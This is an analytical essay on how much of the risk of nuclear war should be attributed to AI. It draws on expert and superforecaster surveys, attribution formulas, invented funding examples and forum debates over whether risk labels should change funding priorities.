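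The two groups also differed on mistaken launches, which matter for AI because they are what a false alarm would cause. The median expert thought an inadvertent nuclear explosion by 2030 was slightly more likely than a deliberate one, at 1.3% against 1%. The median superforecaster thought it was only a fifth as likely, at 0.1% against 0.5%. This difference may help explain why superforecasters expected less from the AI policy, though the published medians aren't enough to confirm it.

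A person's overall forecast has to lie between their forecast if an event happens and their forecast if it doesn't, but some participants put both above the overall forecast or both below it. Williams and colleagues dropped these answers, along with those that conflicted with the participant's written reasons. This removed fewer than 5% of all forecasts but affected 50 of the 151 participants. Such mistakes aren't surprising in a survey that took the median participant nine hours. A question about AI's share would require the same kind of reasoning, so it would be wise to show participants the share their answers imply and let them revise it.

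### Forecasts of AI in nuclear command

In 2022 the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, and the forecasting platform Metaculus tried to predict how much AI would be used in nuclear command. *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (Wehsener, Walker and colleagues, 2022) reports a 20% chance that the United States would make neural networks, the basis of most modern AI, an essential part of its nuclear command systems by 2028. For China the figure was 15%. Qualifying uses included choosing targets, planning missile trajectories and removing noise from signals.

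Those figures look low because the change also had to become public by 2038 to count. One forecaster thought there was a 60% chance that the United States would make the change and a 35% chance that this would become known, which gives 21%. For China, the same forecaster's numbers were 70% and 15%, which give about 10%. The forecasters thought China was more likely than the United States to adopt the technology, so anyone who read the published medians as estimates of AI use in each country's nuclear command would rank the two countries in the wrong order.

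Forecasts like these supply only one of the two numbers needed for AI's share by this route. The other is how much AI multiplies the risk of war when it is present. If p is the chance that AI is in nuclear command and r is the multiplier, then:

AI's share = p(r − 1) / (1 + p(r − 1))

With the forecaster's 60% and an invented multiplier of 1.2, the share would be 0.12 / 1.12, or about 11%. With a multiplier of 2, it would be 38%. The 2022 project had no question about the multiplier. The formula also assumes that nothing else makes both the use of AI and war more likely, which is doubtful for states in a hostile rivalry.

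By 2026 the first number was probably much higher. For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 specialists, most of whom had worked for the US government, between April and July. The foreword describes AI as spreading into the sensing, warning and decision-support parts of nuclear command. Respondents leaned against using AI in nuclear command, and the outcome they feared most was an accident rather than an attack by an adversary.

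The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, an announcement of the same survey, adds that 76% of 42 specialists in nuclear and related weapons expected AI to affect nuclear deterrence or strategic stability. This figure doesn't measure how much of the risk comes from AI. Those who expected an effect could all be right if AI changed the probability of nuclear war by only a hundredth, or if it made war less likely.

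### Forecasts of AI catastrophes

In 2021 Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked researchers in AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had led to an existential catastrophe and estimate how likely various scenarios were to have caused it. One scenario was a war between people that AI had made worse, where the catastrophe would not have happened without AI. This is one of the few surveys to treat AI explicitly as a risk factor for war.

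The survey's question gives the proportion of AI catastrophes that come through war, not the proportion of war catastrophes that depend on AI. Suppose a researcher puts the chance of an existential catastrophe due to AI at 10% and thinks a fifth of that risk, or 2 percentage points, comes through war. If the total risk of an existential catastrophe through war is 2.5 points, AI accounts for 80% of it, but if the total is 8 points, AI's share is only 25%. The survey's war scenario also wasn't limited to nuclear weapons.

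Under the definition, a catastrophe was due to AI if people could have avoided it by developing, using or governing AI differently. Taken literally, this includes a nuclear war in 2050 that a safe and very capable AI would have prevented had someone built one. AI's share is then measured against a world with better AI, and perhaps more of it, rather than a world without AI. It isn't clear how many respondents read the definition that way.

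In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, which comes closest to a direct question about AI's share, the median expert attributed 67% of catastrophic risk to AI if progress is rapid and roughly 30% if it is slow. The institute calculated each respondent's ratio before taking the median, so these shares avoid the problem with the six policies.

But neither figure can be used as AI's share of nuclear war risk. Both cover every kind of catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, and AI's share of the nuclear risk could vary widely without changing the overall figure. In both of the invented cases below, the total risk is 15% and AI accounts for 10 of the 15 points.

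| | Catastrophes due to AI without nuclear war | Nuclear wars that depend on AI | Other nuclear wars | AI's share of nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case | 9 points | 1 point | 5 points | 17% |
| Second case | 5 points | 5 points | 5 points | 50% |

### Asking for the share directly

Research on climate and war offers a better model. Katharine Mach and colleagues (2019), in *Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict*, had eleven experts from several disciplines estimate the share of armed conflict risk over the past century that climate had influenced. Their best estimates ranged from 3% to 20%. The experts also judged poverty and weak governments to be much more important than climate. For the future, they considered specific amounts of warming, so it was clear which scenario each estimate described.

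Attributing war risk to climate is similar to attributing it to AI, because climate rarely starts a war by itself and works through other causes that would be dangerous anyway. Individual interviews followed by group discussion also gave the experts a chance to notice when they understood the same question differently.

Two features would need to change. The 3% to 20% isn't necessarily a counterfactual share, because a conflict that climate "influenced" might have happened without it. Mach and colleagues also dealt mainly with conflicts inside countries, which offer many past cases to study. Specialists with that much evidence still differed by a factor of almost seven, so specialists on AI and nuclear war would probably differ by more.

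A survey on AI could use the same approach with a stricter question. Respondents would estimate the chance that nuclear weapons will kill more than 10 million people by 2045, and then the chance if governments had agreed in 2027 to stop racing for a lead in AI, with the rivalry up to that date unchanged. Comparing the two answers would give each person's estimate of the race's share of the risk. Adding a second comparison, such as a world in which AI stays out of nuclear command, would show how much the answer depends on what people imagine in AI's place. Repeating both questions for a future in which the Taiwan dispute had been settled would give the first real estimate of how strongly AI and a territorial dispute interact.

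## What the choice of attribution changes for priorities

Until someone runs such a survey, a funder who wants to rank AI against nuclear war has to guess how much of the nuclear risk is due to AI. The test below shows whether that guess could change the ranking. It assumes that half of all nuclear catastrophes would not happen without AI, and the funder moves that half from the nuclear figure to the AI figure. It also assumes that, before the move, the nuclear figure included all of these catastrophes and the AI figure included none.

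| Forecast | AI before | Nuclear before | AI after | Nuclear after | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, existential catastrophe | 10% | 0.1% | 10.05% | 0.05% | AI both times |
| Superforecasters, catastrophe | 2.13% | 4% | 4.13% | 2% | Nuclear before, AI after |
| Superforecasters, extinction | 0.38% | 0.074% | 0.417% | 0.037% | AI both times |
| Specialists, catastrophe | 12% | 8% | 16% | 4% | AI both times |
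| Specialists, extinction | 3% | 0.55% | 3.275% | 0.275% | AI both times |

The first row uses Toby Ord's 2020 estimates. The others use median forecasts for 2100 from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which defines a catastrophe as an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity. The specialists' rows combine AI experts' forecasts for AI with nuclear experts' forecasts for nuclear weapons, which come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*.

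Attributing nuclear risk to AI hardly changes priorities under Ord's figures, because he thinks AI is a hundred times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe. Even if all of the nuclear risk were due to AI, his AI figure would rise only from 10% to 10.1%. In 2024 Ord said that nuclear risk had gone up, but tripling his nuclear figure would still leave AI far ahead.

The ranking changes only for the superforecasters' estimates of catastrophe. To reverse a ranking, the funder has to move more than half the gap between the two figures from nuclear war to AI. The gap here is 1.87 percentage points, so AI's share of nuclear risk has to be above about 23%. If the share were 20%, AI's risk would be 2.93% and nuclear war's would still be higher, at 3.2%.

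The assumption that the AI figure included none of these wars is doubtful, since XPT forecasters named nuclear weapons as one way AI could cause a catastrophe. But however much the original figures overlapped, AI ranks first if these wars are counted only as AI risk, and nuclear war ranks first if they are counted only as nuclear risk. If the superforecasters had already included all 2 points of AI-linked war in their AI figure, counting those wars only as AI risk would give 2.13% for AI and 2% for nuclear war. Counting them only as nuclear risk would give 0.13% for AI and 4% for nuclear war.

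A bigger weakness is the age of the forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that the tournament's first questions have already resolved and that participants made their last changes in October 2022. AI has advanced a great deal since then. If the same superforecasters now put the probability of a non-nuclear AI catastrophe above 4% and left their nuclear figure unchanged, AI would come first under either rule.

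The move could also mislead a funder without changing the order. Someone who divided a budget in proportion to the superforecasters' figures would give nuclear work 65% of the money before the move and 33% after it. With Ord's figures, nuclear work's share would drop from about 1% to 0.5%. Nuclear work would lose about half its budget in both cases, although the wars would be just as likely as before.

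### A large share can be a poor target

Dividing money in proportion to risk would be a mistake even if everyone agreed on the lists. A funder needs to know the marginal effect, which is how much one more unit of money or work would reduce the risk.

In the example of the two rivals, where half of the 12% risk depends on the AI race, the best realistic agreement on AI would lower the risk by 1.5 percentage points. Suppose a $10 million campaign would make that agreement 2 percentage points more likely. The campaign would then lower the expected risk by 2% of 1.5 points, or 0.03 points. For the same money, a hotline between the two leaders might prevent one in every hundred wars, whatever their cause. That would lower the risk by 0.12 points, and half of that reduction, 0.06 points, would come from preventing wars that depend on AI. The hotline would therefore prevent twice as many AI-linked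 wars as the AI campaign.

These numbers are invented, and a cheap, popular AI agreement could easily be a better choice than an expensive hotline. But in the 2024 survey, the median nuclear specialist expected a crisis communications network to reduce risk slightly more than the policy on AI in nuclear command would. That is some reason to take the hotline's advantage seriously, although the survey didn't compare their costs.

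XPT participants also seem to have distinguished between the size of a risk and the value of more work on it. Hadshar reports that the organisers asked them how they would divide an extra $10,000 and the time of 100 new researchers, and how they would divide $50 billion if nobody were yet spending anything on catastrophic risks. AI got the largest allocation in almost every case, even from superforecasters, who thought a nuclear catastrophe was almost twice as likely as an AI one. The exception was the $50 billion question in the survey after the tournament, where superforecasters put nuclear risk first and AI second. One explanation is that they thought AI should get less money in total than nuclear risk but was underfunded at the time.

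Another possible explanation is that superforecasters were ranking the risks by a different threshold. The $10,000 question was about existential risk, and they thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction.

People often estimate marginal effects from a problem's size, how easy it is to make progress on it (tractability) and how little others already spend on it (neglectedness). Moving wars between lists can distort these estimates, because it changes the size of each problem but not the spending figures. Vasco Grilo, a contractor for ALLFED, a charity that studies how to feed people after a global disaster, estimated that about $4 billion was spent on nuclear risk in 2020 and $114 million on AI safety research in 2023. The table divides the superforecasters' risk figures by these amounts.

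| | AI | Nuclear | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk per $1 billion spent, before the move | 18.7 points | 1.0 point | 19 to 1 |
| Risk per $1 billion spent, after the move | 36.2 points | 0.5 points | 73 to 1 |

AI now looks almost four times as neglected relative to nuclear war, although spending on both is unchanged. The error is comparing the risk of wars caused by a false alarm or a race with the budget for AI safety research, most of which probably does little to prevent them. Much of the spending that could prevent them is in the nuclear budget. It would be better to compare the risk of AI-linked nuclear wars with all the spending that reduces it, whichever budget it comes from.

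### When two programmes prevent the same war

Suppose an AI programme tests warning software and persuades armed forces to reject unreliable versions, while a nuclear programme sets up a hotline so leaders can check alarms with each other. With neither programme, AI false alarms would start a nuclear war in 12 of 1,000 possible futures. Each programme costs $10 million. The last two columns show the value of the wars prevented minus the cost, for a funder who would pay $3 million to prevent war in one of the 1,000 futures and for one who would pay $6 million.

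| Programmes funded | Wars left | Wars prevented | Net value at $3 million | Net value at $6 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 12 | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| AI programme only | 4 | 8 | $14 million | $38 million |
| Nuclear programme only | 6 | 6 | $8 million | $26 million |
| Both | 2 | 10 | $10 million | $40 million |

The AI programme alone would prevent 8 wars, and the nuclear programme alone would prevent 6. These figures add up to 14, more than the 12 wars there were to prevent. Together the programmes would prevent only 10, because in 4 of the futures either one would have been enough.

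Each programme therefore has two correct values, depending on whether the other exists. The AI testing programme prevents 8 wars if there is no hotline, but only 4 beyond those the hotline prevents if there is one. The hotline prevents 6 wars without the testing, but only 2 beyond those the testing prevents. Anyone evaluating one programme first has to find out whether the other will exist.

A funder deciding on both programmes should value each possible combination, as in the table. If preventing a war is worth $3 million, each programme looks worthwhile when judged alone, but the best choice is to fund only the AI programme. Adding the hotline would prevent 2 more wars, a benefit worth $6 million, at a cost of $10 million. If preventing a war is worth $6 million, that benefit rises to $12 million and the funder should pay for both.

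Two foundations that have decided to run both programmes may still want to divide the credit or the cost. The Shapley division gives the AI programme credit for preventing 6 wars and the hotline credit for preventing 4, so the foundations could split the $20 million into $12 million and $8 million. At $3 million a war, however, the hotline's credit for 4 wars would wrongly appear to justify funding it, because it prevents only 2 more.

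Funders can make the opposite mistake when programmes need each other. If the hotline helped only when leaders had test results to discuss, and the tests helped only when leaders could discuss them over the hotline, neither programme would prevent any wars alone. Two foundations that each assessed one programme on its own would fund neither, even if the two together could prevent 10 wars.

These values are the same whether the wars are on the AI list or the nuclear list. But a foundation could still set the wrong priorities if it took credit only for preventing wars on its own list. In this example, a nuclear foundation that considered false alarms from AI outside its remit would give the hotline no value and might close it.

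### Whether the labels matter

In the Effective Altruism Forum thread *Is transformative AI the biggest existential risk?*, Eevee (2022) argued that because many dangers are both direct hazards and risk factors, the labels don't matter for setting priorities and only the overall probability of catastrophe does.

That is mostly right. How a war is classified doesn't change whom it kills, or the result of any of the worked examples. But a high overall probability doesn't make something a priority unless somebody can lower it. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gave more useful reasons in the same thread for working on AI alignment. He thought that the risk was not small, that it was plausibly a single technical problem with a single solution, and that it was extremely neglected compared with most other risks. He added that personal fit would matter a great deal in practice. Another commenter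 would have sent people with policy skills to work on pandemics, where it was clearer which policies had to change.

Eevee's own formula also shows why someone who cares only about the total may still need labels. It gives the chance of extinction after a great-power war as a sum:

P(extinction | war) = P(extinction | war, engineered pandemic) + P(extinction | war, transformative AI) + …

This sum can't be right as written, because each term is the chance of extinction once the war and the other hazard have both happened, so two terms of 60% would add up to 120%. The terms should instead be the chance of extinction *through* a pandemic given a war, *through* AI given a war, and so on. Adding those correctly requires assigning each extinction to exactly one route. The assignments don't change the correct total, but people need them to calculate it from its parts.

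Ord, by contrast, thinks risk factors deserve separate attention because they affect several hazards at once. Suppose great-power war added 0.4 percentage points to the risk from each of four hazards. A specialist in any one of them might reasonably treat war as a side issue, and nobody would notice that it added 1.6 points in total.

Michael Chen, who defended Ord's view in the thread, also pointed out a limit to it. He said he could define society's failure to take existential risks seriously enough as a risk factor, and it would be as large as all those risks combined. Chen thought that reducing this factor would still require thinking about the direct risks it acts through, and that AI would be a main focus if it was the largest of them. Similarly, a funder who knows that AI adds 6 points to the risk of nuclear war has a reason to look for ways to reduce that effect, but still has to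 learn how false alarms, submarine tracking and crises work before choosing a project.

### How much nuclear war matters for extinction

If nuclear war almost never led to extinction, its place on a list of extinction risks would hardly matter. Grilo concluded in early 2024 that it almost never would, and put the yearly chance of human extinction from nuclear war at about 6 in a trillion, or about 6 in 10 billion over a century. Ord's estimate for existential catastrophe from nuclear war, a broader category, was 1 in 1,000.

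Grilo's calculation began with three numbers:

- A 1.31% chance each year that someone detonates a nuclear weapon in war, based on a Metaculus forecast.
- A 4.22% chance that the world then produces too little food, based on a simulation of how many weapons would explode, how much soot they would put into the upper atmosphere and how far harvests would fall.
- A one in a million chance that humanity dies out if there is too little food.

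Multiplied together, these give about 5.5 in 10 billion. Grilo's other estimate, based on the death tolls of past wars, was almost 10,000 times lower. He combined the two by taking their geometric mean, the square root of their product.

The last number on the list has the weakest support. Grilo based it on the typical lifespan of a mammal species, about a million years. A commenter objected that this figure describes species in general, not one whose food supply has just collapsed. Grilo replied that humans are so much safer than other mammals that only a severe food shortage would put them in a similar position, but this is a possible analogy rather than evidence about famine.

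Another commenter thought any figure this low was overconfident. They argued that if there is even a 10% chance that the true yearly risk is above 0.001%, the overall estimate should be at least 0.0001%, about 170,000 times Grilo's figure. Grilo answered that for the superforecasters to be right, his model would have to miss 99.9998% of the risk. The commenter didn't find that surprising, since models of mortgage-backed securities in 2007 had also made the collapse of those securities look almost impossible.

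The commenter seems to have the better argument. The geometric mean adds to the problem because it pulls the result towards the lower estimate. Someone who gave each of Grilo's two estimates an even chance of being right should use the ordinary average, which is about 47 times higher than the geometric mean. That average is still tiny, and even if Grilo's result were a thousand times too low, nuclear war would not be a major direct cause of extinction.

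Grilo compares this figure with a guess of 0.001% a year for extinction from AI, which is 1.7 million times as high, so he recommends that donors who want to reduce extinction risk focus on AI. With these figures, moving half of the nuclear risk to the AI list would make no noticeable difference. Grilo still thinks nuclear war matters, but he thinks donors should judge nuclear work by the deaths it prevents. He guessed that lobbying for smaller arsenals was about 50 times as cost-effective as the top charities recommended by the charity evaluator GiveWell.

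Carl Shulman, who has long written on existential risk, replied in the comments. He agreed that nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly and thought Ord's figure too high, but he argued that most of the existential risk from nuclear war is indirect. A war that destroyed the current nuclear powers could end international cooperation and lead to the release of biological weapons. A war that wrecked the NATO countries and left China dominant just as powerful AI arrived could also make permanent totalitarian rule more likely.

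These effects wouldn't have to be large to outweigh the direct ones. Suppose a full-scale nuclear war has a 5% chance this century, as Ord guessed, and would raise the risk of existential catastrophe by other routes by 1 percentage point. It would then add 0.05 percentage points to the risk this century. That is more than 800,000 times Grilo's direct figure for a century, but half of Ord's.

Grilo was not persuaded. He would not be surprised if the chance of a nuclear war leading to permanent AI-backed rule this century was below 1 in 100 million, and he asked for evidence about biological weapons. He also thought it would be a suspicious coincidence if preventing nuclear war were the best way to prevent permanent dictatorship, since people could work on preventing dictatorship directly. This is a good argument about where to spend money, but it doesn't show that the indirect risk is small.

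Shulman had also warned that the direct risk could grow. In a 2020 comment on *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction*, he noted that the world had more than 70,000 nuclear weapons at the peak of the Cold War and about 14,000 when he was writing, and that richer economies could now afford far more. A new arms race could therefore make both men's estimates of the direct risk out of date.

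Shulman and Grilo disagree enormously about what a nuclear war would do to the long-term future, but in most cases both would spend the next dollar for that future on AI risk. Shulman said he had favoured spending less than 1% as much on nuclear risk as on AI at the margin, because he thought AI risk was larger, nearer, more tractable and more neglected.

If Shulman is right about the indirect effects, nuclear war can make AI more dangerous, so some of the risk on the AI list depends on nuclear war. A funder that moved AI-linked wars to the AI list and then cut its nuclear budget might cut work that also reduces AI risk.

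### Responsibility, budgets and public communication

Labels still affect who is expected to act. A 2022 US law requires the secretary of homeland security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years. The resulting report by RAND (2024) covers AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes as separate subjects, but its AI chapter includes a section on nuclear war. The connection is more likely to be overlooked when a different agency is responsible for each subject and none is required to write such a section.

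The International Science Council's *Hazards with escalation potential* (2023) identifies 10 hazards, out of 302, that could escalate into a global catastrophe. It lists AI and climate change separately, as processes that can create or amplify hazards. That description fits AI's role in nuclear war well, but a government that planned only for the 10 hazards might make nobody responsible for AI.

At a foundation, whether a proposal is labelled AI or nuclear often determines which staff read it. Machine learning specialists may be able to judge whether a warning system is reliable but not whether a general would believe it, and nuclear specialists may have the opposite problem. A project on AI in early warning needs both. The foundation could fund it from either budget, as long as one named person is responsible for it and the other team knows about it. It should make this decision separately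 from whether to count the wars under AI risk or nuclear risk.

Labels also affect how the public understands the risk. If a campaign put the risk from AI at 4.13%, many people would probably imagine machines taking over, although nuclear war would account for almost half of that figure. If it put nuclear risk at 2%, people might think the world had become safer. Under the assumptions of the ranking test, it would be clearer to say that there is a 4% chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100, half of which depends on AI, and that AI poses a further 2.13% risk by other routes.
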